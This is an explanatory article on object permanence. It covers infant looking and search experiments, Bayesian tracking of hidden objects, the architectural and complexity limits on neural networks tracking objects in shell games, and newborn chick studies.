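# Object permanence in machine learning systems: how it is tested and whether it has to be trained

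## What object permanence is and how it is tested in infants

Object permanence is the expectation that an object continues to exist somewhere while it is out of sight. An adult who watches a ball roll behind a sofa assumes that the ball is now behind the sofa. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who began the study of object permanence, concluded that young infants do not make this assumption. Psychologists have since debated when the expectation appears and how to detect it in a child who cannot yet talk. Machine learning researchers have adapted the infant tests for artificial systems that process video, answer questions or move around simulated rooms. They want to know whether a system acquires the expectation from general training or whether developers have to train for it specifically or build it in.

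Objects go out of sight in two main ways. In occlusion, something stands between the object and the viewer. In containment, the object is inside another object and moves with it.

### Abilities that resemble object permanence

Tracking a visible object means following it with the eyes, or computing its position, while it remains in view. The object's position can be seen at every moment, so successful tracking is not evidence of object permanence. The distinction is less clear when the object passes briefly behind something. Piaget noticed that infants of four to nine months who lose sight of a moving object look for it further along its path, but he regarded this as the continuation of an eye movement that began while the object was in view.

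Recognising an object when it returns requires remembering what it looked like, but not assuming anything about where it was in the meantime. A security system can match a face at a building's exit with a face at the entrance without representing where the person was in between. Kaldy and Leslie (2005), who tested infants of six and a half months, distinguish individuation, noticing that a new object is present, from identification, working out which object it is. Infants have trouble using an object's features for either purpose. A child may therefore expect something behind a screen and still not notice when a different toy comes out.

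Tracking a hidden object as it moves is harder than expecting it to still exist. *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds’ Search Performance* describes Piaget's task for this ability. An experimenter puts an object into a container in full view of the child, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the object there, and shows the child the empty container. The child has to infer that the object is behind the screen. Piaget thought that children could not do this until near the age of two. A younger child who fails may still expect the object to exist but have lost track of where it is.

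Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, distinguish three things an infant might realise about a stationary hidden object: that it continues to exist, that it keeps its features and position, and that it still obeys the physical rules that govern visible things. Some tests of permanence, including the best-known one, work only if the infant also understands a physical rule.

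### Search tests

In Piaget's basic procedure, an experimenter shows an infant an attractive toy, covers it with a cloth while the infant watches, and waits to see whether the infant lifts the cloth and takes the toy. Before about nine months, infants do not try, although they can lift a cloth and grasp a toy. Piaget divided the development of the object concept into six stages, summarised in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985). Permanence begins in the fourth stage, at about nine months, when infants start to remove obstacles. In the fifth stage, they can follow an object that they see someone move from one hiding place to another, and in the sixth, they can account for moves that they do not see.

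Piaget preferred search to anticipatory looking because search shows whether the infant will try another action when the first one fails. Before the fourth stage, an infant who loses a ball behind a cushion continues the same reach and then gives up. In the fourth stage, the infant lifts the cushion, pulls it aside or gropes behind it. Piaget took this variety of attempts to mean that the infant now thinks of the ball as a thing with its own location rather than as a product of the infant's own action.

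Infants who pass this test still make a mistake that psychologists call the A-not-B error. The experimenter hides a toy at place A, the infant finds it there, and they repeat this several times. Then the experimenter hides the toy at place B, equally close, while the infant watches. Infants of nine or ten months often reach for A again, but most stop doing so by about 12 months. Piaget took the error as a sign that object permanence was still fragile. Baillargeon and colleagues mention explanations that don't require a gap in object permanence, including weak memory for locations, interference from the earlier hidings, and difficulty in holding back a practised movement. The psychologists Linda Smith and Esther Thelen got 10-month-olds to search correctly by having them stand for the B trial, which changes how they reach but not how the toy is hidden.

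### The rotating-screen experiment

Search tests only work with infants who can plan a reach. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried to test infants without requiring them to reach, often by tracking their eyes as objects passed behind screens, and he reported object permanence by five months of age. Other researchers found confounds in his results or could not replicate them, according to *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024). Baillargeon and colleagues then adapted habituation, a technique from research on infant perception in which an experimenter shows an infant one event until the infant loses interest, then measures how long the infant looks at something else. Their adaptation, the violation-of-expectation method, compares the response to a possible event with the response to a matched impossible one.

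Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage on which a hinged wooden screen lay flat. The screen rotated 180 degrees away from the infant and back, like a drawbridge. This was repeated until the infant's looking time had fallen by at least half, which took about seven trials. An experimenter then stood a yellow box behind the screen, in its path. The infant could see the box while the screen lay flat, but the screen hid it as it rose.

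Each infant then saw two test events in alternation, three times each. In the possible event, the screen rotated 120 degrees, met the box and came back. In the impossible event, it rotated a full 180 degrees, as if through the box, and came back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror, changing the lighting mid-swing to switch the infant's view between the stage with the box and a second stage without one. Observers who could not see the stage timed how long the infant looked at each event.

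By the time of the test, the infant has lost interest in the full swing but has not yet seen the short one. An infant for whom the box no longer exists should look longer at the short swing because it is new. An infant who takes the box to be still there, and who expects solid things to block one another, has a reason to look longer at the full swing, because the box should have prevented it.

The 21 infants, with a mean age of 5 months and 12 days, looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004), and did so on all three pairs of trials. In a control experiment, 22 other infants saw the same two movements with the box off to one side, so both movements were possible. They had no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

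In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger infants. The possible swing was 112 degrees, and a control group saw no box. Another group saw a Mr. Potato Head toy instead of the box. The toy was shorter, so the possible swing was 135 degrees. The table gives mean looking times in seconds.

| Infants | Behind the screen | Full swing | Shorter swing |
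|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months (12 infants) | box | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months (12) | nothing | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, fast to habituate (9) | box | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, slow to habituate (11) | box | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, fast to habituate (12) | toy | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, slow to habituate (12) | toy | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The effect is large at four and a half months, and it disappears without the box. The evidence is weaker for three and a half months, the age that later work often cites. The younger infants as a whole showed no reliable difference. A difference appeared only when Baillargeon, after inspecting the data, separated the infants who had habituated within six or seven trials from the slower ones. The same rule then produced the same pattern in the group that saw the toy, so the first result is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. Still, the finding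 applies to only about half of the infants at that age.

### Why the two kinds of test give different ages

Looking tests put object permanence at three and a half to five months, and search tests put it at eight to ten months. The results conflict most when both kinds of test use two hiding places. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* reports that eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong place, yet nine-month-olds search in the wrong place themselves.

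Baillargeon and colleagues attributed the delay in searching to infants' difficulty combining actions. To get a toy from under a cloth, an infant must remove the cloth and then grasp the toy, and Piaget's observations suggest that infants begin to combine actions on different objects in this way at about nine months. They thought forgetting was a less likely cause because the infants in their study had remembered the box for at least three seconds, and perhaps as long as ten, and few search tasks require infants to remember an object for longer.

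Later experiments weakened the explanation that young infants fail to search for hidden objects because they cannot plan the necessary actions. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) found no support for it and judged their results consistent with a real lack of object permanence in young infants. In *Infants' Object Search*, Shinskey (2002) gave infants of 6 and 10 months visible and hidden objects that they could retrieve with little or no combining of actions. The six-month-olds still searched significantly less for the hidden objects, which would be unexpected if planning were the only obstacle.

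A third account treats memory for a hidden object as a matter of degree. A weak memory might be enough to make an infant look longer but not enough to make the infant reach. Consistent with this idea, infants appear to search for objects in the dark at an earlier age than they search for objects under a cover, an observation that Shinskey and Munakata (2003) examine. Darkness hides the object without introducing another visible object that competes with the memory. If this account is right, object permanence does not arrive at a single age, and the age an experimenter finds depends on how strong a memory the tested response requires.

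It is also possible that the looking tests do not measure permanence at all.

### The dispute over looking time

Infants tend to keep looking at a sight they are still taking in, and turn to something new only afterwards. In one experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and a new one after 30. In the rotating screen test, the impossible event repeats the familiar full swing, so infants who were still taking in that movement would look longer at it whether or not they remembered the box.

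Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, reran the experiment in a form that could separate the two explanations. They habituated one group of 12 infants to the full swing alone, another to the short swing up to a block, and another to the impossible swing through the block. Every infant then saw all three events, and also the short swing without a block. The researchers modelled each looking time as

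looking time = L ± S ± B ± P

where L is the general level of looking, S the effect of a change in the screen's movement since habituation, B the effect of a change in the presence of the block, and P the effect of impossibility. Each effect enters with a plus sign when the change or the impossibility occurs and with a minus sign when it does not. S and B can themselves be negative, for an infant who prefers the familiar. If surprise at the impossible lengthens looking, P should be positive.

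P did not explain significantly more than S and B did (p = 0.92), and it was not significant when the researchers left S and B out (p = 0.86). In the group that repeated the 1985 conditions, infants looked at the impossible event for 13.9 seconds and at the possible one for 18.7 seconds. This difference was in the opposite direction from the original result, but it was not significant. Infants who habituated to the impossible event also did not take longer to lose interest in it. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those given three familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those given seven.

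This is a serious challenge, but the direct repetition is its weak point. It tested only twelve infants, with one trial of each event, and the first test trial always showed a short swing, so the impossible event never came first. Order had mattered in Baillargeon's 1987 data, where, across both conditions, only the four-and-a-half-month-olds who saw the full swing first looked longer at it. The statistical model of Bogartz and colleagues adjusts for trial order, but the raw averages of 13.9 and 18.7 seconds do not.

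Margoni and colleagues, who include Baillargeon, defend the original interpretation. If infants simply preferred the familiar movement, they should have looked longer at it even without a box, but infants in the control groups did not. Infants who habituated quickly should have tired of the familiar movement and preferred something new, yet they were the ones who looked longer at the impossible event. Some later experiments also found the effect without preliminary trials, so the infants had no chance to become familiar with the movement beforehand.

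Perhaps their best evidence comes from an experiment with toy rabbits. Infants of five and a half months watched a tall rabbit and a short rabbit pass behind a screen, one at a time. The experimenters then used a screen with a high window. The tall rabbit should have appeared in the window as it passed, but it did not. Infants looked longer at this event than at the one in which the short rabbit passed below the window. Other infants were first shown two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, which gave them a way to explain the event, and they looked about equally at both events. Critics had proposed that infants attend only to the strip of screen level with the rabbit's face, which includes the window for the tall rabbit but not for the short one. That could explain why the first group looked longer at the tall rabbit's event, but it hardly explains why the second group did not.

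The largest recent review is more relevant to the looking-time method than to the rotating-screen experiment. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer (0.29 standard deviations) at an unexpected event than at an expected one, which measures the effect of surprise. In the same studies, they looked about 1.7 seconds longer (0.24 standard deviations) at that expected but visually new event than at the last familiar one, which measures the effect of visual novelty.

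The surprise and novelty effects varied with different factors, which suggests that surprise is not just a response to novelty. Infants who habituated faster responded more to visual novelty but no more than other infants to unexpected events. The surprise effect was larger in younger infants, while the novelty effect did not vary with age. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, and correcting for it lowered the surprise effect to 0.17 or 0.23, still above zero. The review is therefore evidence against the claim that looking-time effects are only noise or novelty. However, it covers events with people and other agents as well as physical events, and it does not include the 1985 and 1987 papers, so it does not establish whether infants of three and a half months remember the box.

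Paulus (2022) argues that the violation-of-expectation method rests on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychology should abandon it, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. Measuring pupil size instead of looking time has not resolved the disagreement. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (Pätzold and Liszkowski, 2020) found the effect only at the older age, well after infants begin to search successfully for hidden objects. *ManyBabies 5*, a large collaborative project, set out to test when infants shift from preferring the familiar to preferring the new, because much of the argument depends on assumptions about that shift. The evidence that infants have some memory of hidden objects at around five months seems stronger than the evidence against it, mainly because of the control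 conditions. The evidence for such memory at three and a half months is much weaker.

Margoni and colleagues, who defend the method, say it can show only whether infants have a particular expectation, and that a difference in looking time that is twice as large does not mean twice as much surprise. The same caution applies to the surprise scores that researchers compute for neural networks.

### Terms from machine learning

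Baillargeon left open where the expectation comes from. Infants might be born with it, or with a mechanism that learns it from a limited set of observations. Experimenters can't control everything an infant sees. They can come close with a newborn chick, and they can control an artificial system's experience completely.

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in an image, into another, such as a prediction of what the image shows. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. The weights determine what the network computes, and programmers don't write them by hand.

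Training sets the network's weights. The network produces an output for each example, and a formula called the objective scores how far that output is from the desired one. The training program then changes every weight slightly to improve the score, and repeats this over many examples. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use or test the network.

Prediction error is the difference between what a network predicted and what happened next. Researchers can train a network to predict video by reducing this error, without labeling any data, because the frames that follow provide the correct answer. After training, they can use the error as a measure of surprise by comparing its size for a possible and an impossible event.

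Context is the text or frames that a model has as input when it produces its next output. If a video model's context covers the last five seconds and a ball went behind a screen ten seconds ago, the disappearance is no longer in its input. The model can then account for the ball only if it keeps some other record of it. A failure may therefore come from the limit on the input, even if the model would have predicted that the ball was still there while the disappearance was in its context.

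General training means training on ordinary video or text with an objective that does not refer to hidden objects. Explicit training can mean any of three methods, which researchers can use alone or together. The first is to give the network the true locations of objects it cannot see, often from a simulator, and penalise it for wrong answers. The second is to train on data built around hiding, such as thousands of clips in which balls roll behind screens. The objective may still be plain prediction, but someone has chosen what the network has to predict. The third is to use an architecture with a place reserved for each object, so that a record of the object can persist after the object leaves the image, which means the designer supplies part of the solution before any learning begins.

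A claim that a network learned object permanence "without being taught" may be true in one sense and false in another. For example, a network that never receives a position label may have trained only on scenes in which objects are hidden. General training also includes hidden objects, since people in ordinary video walk behind cars and put things into bags, but nobody chose the training material, objective or design to make the network keep track of objects that are out of view.

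## What a system needs in order to keep track of a hidden object

One video shows a ball rolling behind a screen and staying there. Another shows the same screen but never a ball. Once the ball is hidden, the frames of the two videos are identical. A program that processes each frame separately will therefore give the same answer for both from then on, however good it is at recognising balls.

*Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) describes the usual design for vision systems, the feedforward network, which passes information once through its layers from image to output. Such a network can learn to name whatever is visible, but it cannot use earlier observations to interpret the present frame. To represent a hidden object, a system needs a record of the past and a rule for updating that record while the object is out of sight. Engineers have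 long used such a rule to track vehicles with imperfect sensors.

### The belief-state update

A belief state is a probability for each possible condition of the world, given everything observed so far. For a single object, it consists of the probability q that the object exists and a probability for each place it might be if it does. The Bayes filter, the standard method for keeping a belief state up to date, uses this summary instead of the whole history, so it doesn't need old frames. It alternates between predicting and updating.

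The prediction step moves the belief forward in time before any new observation arrives. Zetterqvist, Gustafsson and Hendeby (2026), in *Bernoulli Filtering for Multi-Sensor Tracking with Thresholded Measurements*, give the rule for existence, which in simpler notation is

predicted q = b(1 − q) + sq

where b is the probability that an object appears where there was none, and s is the probability that an existing object survives to the next moment. A model of motion does the same for places. If a ball was rolling at somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second when it disappeared, and kept its speed, then two seconds later it is between 1.6 and 2.4 metres further on. The belief about where the ball is spreads out in the meantime, although the belief that it exists need not weaken at all.

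In this notation, object permanence is the assumption that s stays very close to 1 when the object is out of view. s has to be that close to 1 because the prediction step repeats with every frame. At 30 frames per second, with s = 0.99 and no new objects appearing, a belief of 0.99 that the object exists would fall to 0.73 in one second and to 0.05 in ten, even with no evidence that the object had gone.

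The update step then weighs the new observation by Bayes' rule. Let d be the probability that the system would detect the object if the object were there. When the system detects nothing,

new q = q(1 − d) / (1 − dq)

The numerator is the probability that the object is there and the system missed it. The denominator is the total probability of detecting nothing, so it also measures how strongly the system expected an empty view. If d varies by location, the formula uses its average over the places where the object might be. The formula is a special case of the rule that Berry and Bucci (2019) use in *Obstructed Target Tracking in Urban Environments* to follow a moving target among tall buildings.

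### A box behind a screen

Suppose a system has recorded someone putting a box behind a screen and assigns a 99% probability to the box being there. Nobody moves the box, so s = 1 and b = 0, and only the update step matters. The detector misses 10% of visible boxes and never reports a box that isn't there.

While the screen is up, the detector cannot find the box, so d = 0. The formula gives 0.99 × 1 / 1 = 0.99, however many empty frames follow. Once someone removes the screen, d = 0.9. If the detector still reports nothing, the formula gives 0.099 / 0.109, or about 0.91. Two more misses lower the belief much further.

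| What happens | d | Probability that the box is there |
|---|---|---|
| Screen standing, nothing detected | 0 | 0.99 |
| Screen gone, first miss | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Second miss | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Third miss | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The odds that the box is there start at 99 to 1, and each miss divides them by ten because a miss is ten times as likely without a box as with one. Dividing the odds by the same factor each time produces uneven drops in probability.

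The detector's output is the same in every row of the table. An empty reading is evidence that the box is absent only once the screen is gone, because the detector would find nothing either way while the screen is up. Only d differs between the two cases, so a system has to represent the screen to keep track of the box. A system that kept using d = 0.9 while the screen was up would put the probability that the box was still there near zero after three frames. Tracking software in cars can lose a pedestrian behind a van in the same way.

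The example treats each miss as independent evidence. But a detector that misses a box once because of poor light will probably miss it again for the same reason, and then three misses are much weaker evidence than the table indicates.

An empty reading can also make a hiding place more likely. Suppose the system is still 99% sure that the box exists, but the box is equally likely to be behind the screen or on the open floor beside it. One empty reading lowers the probability that the box is on the open floor from 0.495 to 0.09 and raises the probability that it is behind the screen from 0.495 to 0.89. The probability that the box exists falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. Tracking engineers call this negative information, and *Split Happens!* (2022) builds it into a filter by making the chance of detection depend on the sensor's field of view.

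Berry and Bucci tested the idea in a simulation of Manhattan. They placed a sensor in Central Park and had a target travel down a street at 13 metres per second, passing behind buildings. They used a public map of building outlines to compute which areas the sensor could not see, and set the chance of detection in those areas close to zero. They also ruled out positions inside buildings and assumed that new targets first appear in open view. With these changes, the filter followed the target through the hidden stretches without losing it or becoming much less accurate. Without them, repeated missed detections push the target's estimated probability of existence towards zero, and a tracker drops a target that stays hidden for long enough.

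Getting d wrong can make tracking much worse. In a simulation by Zetterqvist and colleagues, the chance of detection depended on where the target was. A filter that accounted for this had 53.9% less tracking error than one that assumed a single fixed value. The error measure combined position errors with missed and false targets.

In all of these trackers, engineers supplied the survival probability, the model of motion and the model of what the sensor can see. A neural network has to get equivalents of these from its training or its design, and may not store any of them as a separate number.

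### Three ways to carry the belief forward

A recurrent network keeps a set of numbers, its state, and computes a new state from the old one whenever a new frame arrives. The Bayes filter has the same form, and Peters and Kriegeskorte note that recurrent networks can implement it, although in 2021 it was still hard to make them do so for natural video. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design for language models, is a good illustration of how such a state can hold on to something. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives its update as

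Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

S is a table of numbers, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the table unchanged when multiplied by it. The vector k works as an address in the table, and v is the content to store there. The number β sets how completely the new content replaces the old, and α sets how much of the whole table is kept at each step. With β = 1 and α = 1, the network erases what it had stored at the address and writes v. With β = 0 and α = 1, the table stays the same, which is right for a stationary object behind a screen. With α = 0.99, the record fades at every step, much as the belief did with a survival probability of 0.99. The network computes α and β from its input, so training determines when it keeps a record or lets it fade. The table stays the same size however long the video is, but the network cannot recover anything it failed to store.

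The transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no such table. It treats its input as a series of tokens, which are small pieces of text or image, and in each layer it combines information from different tokens by an operation called attention:

outputᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼvⱼ

The sum runs over every token j up to and including token i. The network computes each vector vⱼ from token j. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are largest where a query computed from token i matches a key computed from token j. When answering a question at the end of a video, the network can therefore directly use information from the frame in which the ball went behind the screen, even if that was hundreds of frames earlier.

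A transformer can be stateless, meaning that its output depends only on its context and its fixed weights, and still use the past. Most programs that run transformers save the key and value vectors of earlier tokens, but only to avoid recomputing them from the context. The past is available only while it is part of the input, so a dialogue system has no record of a secret that it has never written down.

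A model can also write the state down as it goes. It outputs a sentence such as "the ball is now under the middle cup", which becomes part of the context for the next step. Researchers call this kind of intermediate output a chain of thought. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) had a model write an object's coordinates for every half-second of video before it answered, which raised its accuracy from near chance to 91%. But each entry builds on the one before, so one misread swap can make the final answer wrong, and a sentence that names a single cup doesn't record how uncertain the model was.

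### The limit on a single pass

These methods differ in how many updates they can make in sequence. A recurrent network makes one per frame, and a model that writes down its state makes one per written step. A transformer that answers immediately is limited by its number of layers, because each layer works on the results of the one below. With 40 layers, it performs 40 stages of computation whether the video has ten frames or ten thousand. It can do a lot in parallel within each stage, but tracking an object through a long shuffle seems to require many steps in order.

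Liu and Lee examined whether this restricts what a transformer can track. They defined a problem called TRACKₖ, in which the input is a video of k identical objects moving on a grid of fixed size and the task is to decide whether every object ends where it started. To keep the problem fair, the video must meet two conditions. A simple computation must be able to find the centre of each object in each frame. Any two objects must also stay more than 2D apart, where D is the furthest an object can move between frames, so that there is only one way to match the objects in one frame with those in the next.

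They proved that TRACKₖ is NC1-complete for every fixed k of five or more. NC1 is a class of problems defined by circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, and so the number of steps that must happen in order. *LED* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the standard definitions of NC1 and a related class, TC0. A problem is in NC1 if circuits can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length n. These circuits use NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with a limited number of inputs. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of constant depth can solve it. Their AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs, and they can also use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. In both classes, the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

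Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. For an input of length n, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers without intermediate output can solve only problems in TC0, if its internal numbers have at most about log n digits. Writing intermediate steps first does not help if the number of steps grows only as log n.

A problem is complete for NC1 if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. To show that their problem belongs to NC1, Liu and Lee match the objects in each pair of neighbouring frames, which gives a small rearrangement for each pair. A circuit can then combine the rearrangements two at a time, combine the results two at a time, and so on. A thousand rearrangements take ten rounds and a million take twenty, so the depth grows as the logarithm of the video's length.

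For the second part, Liu and Lee start from a problem that David Barrington proved NC1-complete in 1989, which is to decide whether a list of swaps between neighbours in a row of five items leaves the row unchanged. They turn each swap into a short video clip. One object moves up, across and down into its neighbour's place, while the neighbour moves down, across and up into the first object's place. The other objects stay still, and the two moving objects never come close enough to be confused. Joining the clips in order produces a video in which every object returns to its starting position exactly when the list of swaps leaves the row unchanged. This translation takes almost no computation because each swap is simply replaced with a ready-made clip. Anything that could solve TRACK₅ for every video could therefore also solve Barrington's problem.

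Finding where one object ended up in a shell game takes about as much network depth as finding all five. If a network could always find any one object, five copies could run in parallel, one for each object, and together they would locate all five with little added depth.

The argument shows that no transformer of fixed depth can track five or more identical objects through shuffles of every length in a single pass, but only if TC0 and NC1 are different complexity classes. Most theorists expect them to differ, but nobody has proved it. *Applicative theories can count* (2026), a logic paper published in November, lists the separation among the open problems. A proof from the same month showed that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different, but it does not help separate TC0 from NC1. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), wrote that it provides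 no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

Recurrence avoids the limit because the number of sequential steps grows with the input. In Gated DeltaNet, the update exactly swaps two rows of the table when β = 2 and the address k points equally towards one row and away from the other, so a single update of the state can represent one swap of the cups. Trained models can also show this advantage, up to a point. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a model with recurrent feedback got 97.3% of final arrangements right after 256 operations on five items, compared with 0.85% for the comparison model. However, *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that recurrent models also approach chance on much longer sequences.

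### What the theorem leaves untouched

The theorem does not cover the usual shell game with three cups, for which there is a shortcut. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2 from left to right, and give each swap a code c, the sum of the two positions it exchanges. A ball at position x then moves to c − x, counting in threes so that 3 is the same as 0. The rule also works when the ball's cup is not part of the swap. After three swaps, the ball is at

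c₃ − c₂ + c₁ − x

If the ball starts on the left and the swaps are left with middle (code 1), middle with right (code 3) and left with right (code 2), the sum is 2 − 3 + 1 − 0 = 0, so the ball ends up back on the left. A longer shuffle adds more terms to the sum, but a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can still compute it without following the ball from swap to swap.

Similar shortcuts, made of a fixed number of stages of counting, exist for two and four objects. Mathematicians call the corresponding groups of rearrangements soluble, unlike the group for five objects. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that an idealised transformer, which attends equally to all the best-matching tokens, can solve every soluble problem of this kind at any length. It is unknown whether ordinary attention can do so with the same precision. With lower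 precision, ordinary attention cannot track even two cups through shuffles of every length, which only requires determining whether the number of swaps was odd or even. A transformer may therefore be unable to handle arbitrarily long shuffles of two or three cups, but for a different reason from the one Liu and Lee proved.

The theorem also does not apply to short videos. It concerns a single network that must be right for sequences of every length, and it does not specify the length at which errors begin or how common they would be. If each layer could do one round of combining swaps in pairs, 20 layers would be enough to track five objects through a million swaps. Current video tests involve far fewer swaps, so a failure on five swaps of three cups needs another explanation.

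A network may fail to track a hidden object because training doesn't find a solution, even if the network could represent one. Liu and Lee trained a model with three billion weights on 500 shell-game videos, giving it only the final answers, and after 60 passes through the data it still did no better than chance. They compare this to the difficulty of learning whether a count is odd or even, where seeing only part of the input gives no information about the answer. A partial solution is therefore no more accurate than guessing, so training can't improve gradually toward a complete one.

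Results on text also don't follow the theoretical boundary. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* introduces StateBench, a benchmark in which a model reads a long series of changes to variables and has to give their final values. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well when each change simply replaced an old value. When the changes included swaps, they fell to chance on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. They also fell to chance when the changes added to the old value, although additions of this kind are soluble.

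The task is much easier when the objects look different from one another. If only one cup is red, a system can ignore the shuffle and find the red cup in the last frame, searching all parts of the image at once. Liu and Lee place this version in AC0, a class of constant-depth circuits without majority gates.

The theorem also has little to do with hidden objects. In TRACKₖ every object is visible in every frame, and the second condition excludes videos in which objects overlap. The theorem applies to the shell game because the ball moves with its cup, so a system can infer where the ball is by following the cup, provided it assumes that the ball still exists under the cup. A system might make that assumption and still lose track of the cup, or it might follow the cup perfectly without keeping any record of the ball.

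## Learning in newborn chicks and early network models of infants

Tests on human infants cannot easily show whether object permanence is learned, because even the youngest infants in the looking experiments had spent months watching people and toys go out of sight and come back. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that are active from birth, notes that the infant evidence fits both early learning and an ability that needs no learning.

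Newborn chicks avoid part of this difficulty. An experimenter can hatch them in the dark and control everything they see afterwards. They can walk on their first day, so they can search for things. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and try to stay near it, so they have a reason to look for it when it disappears.

### Chicks that had never seen anything hidden

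Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised each chick alone in a white plastic chamber, 66 by 42 centimetres, with a computer monitor at each end. They carried the chicks there from a dark incubator while wearing night-vision goggles. Nothing in the chamber let a chick see one solid object hide another. They used grain as food because a heap of it does not keep a fixed shape, and they put it in a transparent trough. Cameras in the ceiling recorded where the chick stood.

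In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a red, three-lobed object that moved around an otherwise empty virtual room. Nothing ever passed in front of it. Testing ran from the fifth day to the tenth. The object appeared at the far end of the chamber, and a trial began when the chick walked over to it. Two virtual screens then rose from the floor, one on each side of the object. In some trials, the object moved behind one of them. In others, it stayed still while a screen slid over it and then slid back, taking the object with it. This second event resembles containment, because the chick has to work out the object's position from the screen's movement. The object then stayed hidden for two minutes.

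The chicks completed an average of 1,351 trials each. They spent more time beside the screen that hid the object, both when the object had moved (p = 0.0003) and when the screen had moved (p = 0.005). In the first minute, all eight chicks showed this preference when the object had moved, and seven did when the screen had moved. The preference was weak in the second minute. These averages include late trials, by which time a chick had watched the object disappear hundreds of times. However, Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019), in *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, had also found that chicks develop object permanence within days of hatching, even when they are raised without seeing one object hide another.

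### Thousands of contrary events

In the second experiment, Wood and colleagues gave some chicks evidence against the expectation. For four days, eight new chicks repeatedly watched the object go behind one of two screens. After a delay of up to 20 seconds, the screens sank into the floor. Four of the chicks always saw the object where it had gone, while the other four always saw it where the opposite screen had been. Each rule always held, so a system that simply learned to predict what it saw would have learned whichever rule it was shown.

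Each chick saw thousands of these events. The tests ran from the fifth day to the eighth, and the chicks completed an average of 1,661 trials each. The screens never sank during the tests, so the chicks got no new evidence about where the object was. Both groups preferred the screen that the object had gone behind (p = 0.02 in the natural world and p = 0.03 in the unnatural one), and all eight chicks preferred it in the first minute.

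The experiment had only four chicks in each group, so it could have missed a moderate weakening of the preference. But the chicks in the unnatural world clearly did not adopt the opposite rule, which would have led them to the other screen.

It is less clear whether the chicks had evidence against object permanence itself. The object always came back, so it continued to exist somewhere, but its path was not continuous. The experiment also did not test whether chicks can learn an equally arbitrary rule about objects in plain view. If they cannot, their failure to learn this rule is weak evidence about object permanence in particular.

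### Where the chicks' expectation might come from

Wood and colleagues describe object permanence as an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some conclusions over others before the evidence shows which is right. Such a bias lets an animal draw conclusions beyond what it has seen, as in the first experiment, and limits what it can learn, as in the second.

Wood and colleagues suggest that the bias forms in the egg. Long before the eyes open, the retina produces waves of spontaneous activity. Each wave is a bounded patch that travels along a connected path, much as an object does. Connections between brain cells strengthen or weaken depending on when the cells are active, which favours patterns that change smoothly. A critical period, after which a brain circuit becomes hard to change, might then fix the result, although they call this part speculation. On this account the chick learns to expect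 permanence from signals that its own body generates, which is closer to training on specially chosen data than to general training.

In *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Byrnes (2024) proposes a mechanism that involves no learning. A region of the midbrain, called the superior colliculus in mammals and the optic tectum in birds, turns the eyes and head towards sudden events. Byrnes suggests that it also keeps a map of the surroundings that estimates how likely each point is to contain something worth approaching. New visual evidence changes the estimates, and movement in the image shifts them across the map. Evolution would have built this belief state, and contrary experience would not change its rules. In the trials where the screen moved, a map without this shifting would send the chick to the middle of the room, where the object was last visible.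 Byrnes offers the idea as a hunch, without direct evidence that the region works this way in chicks.

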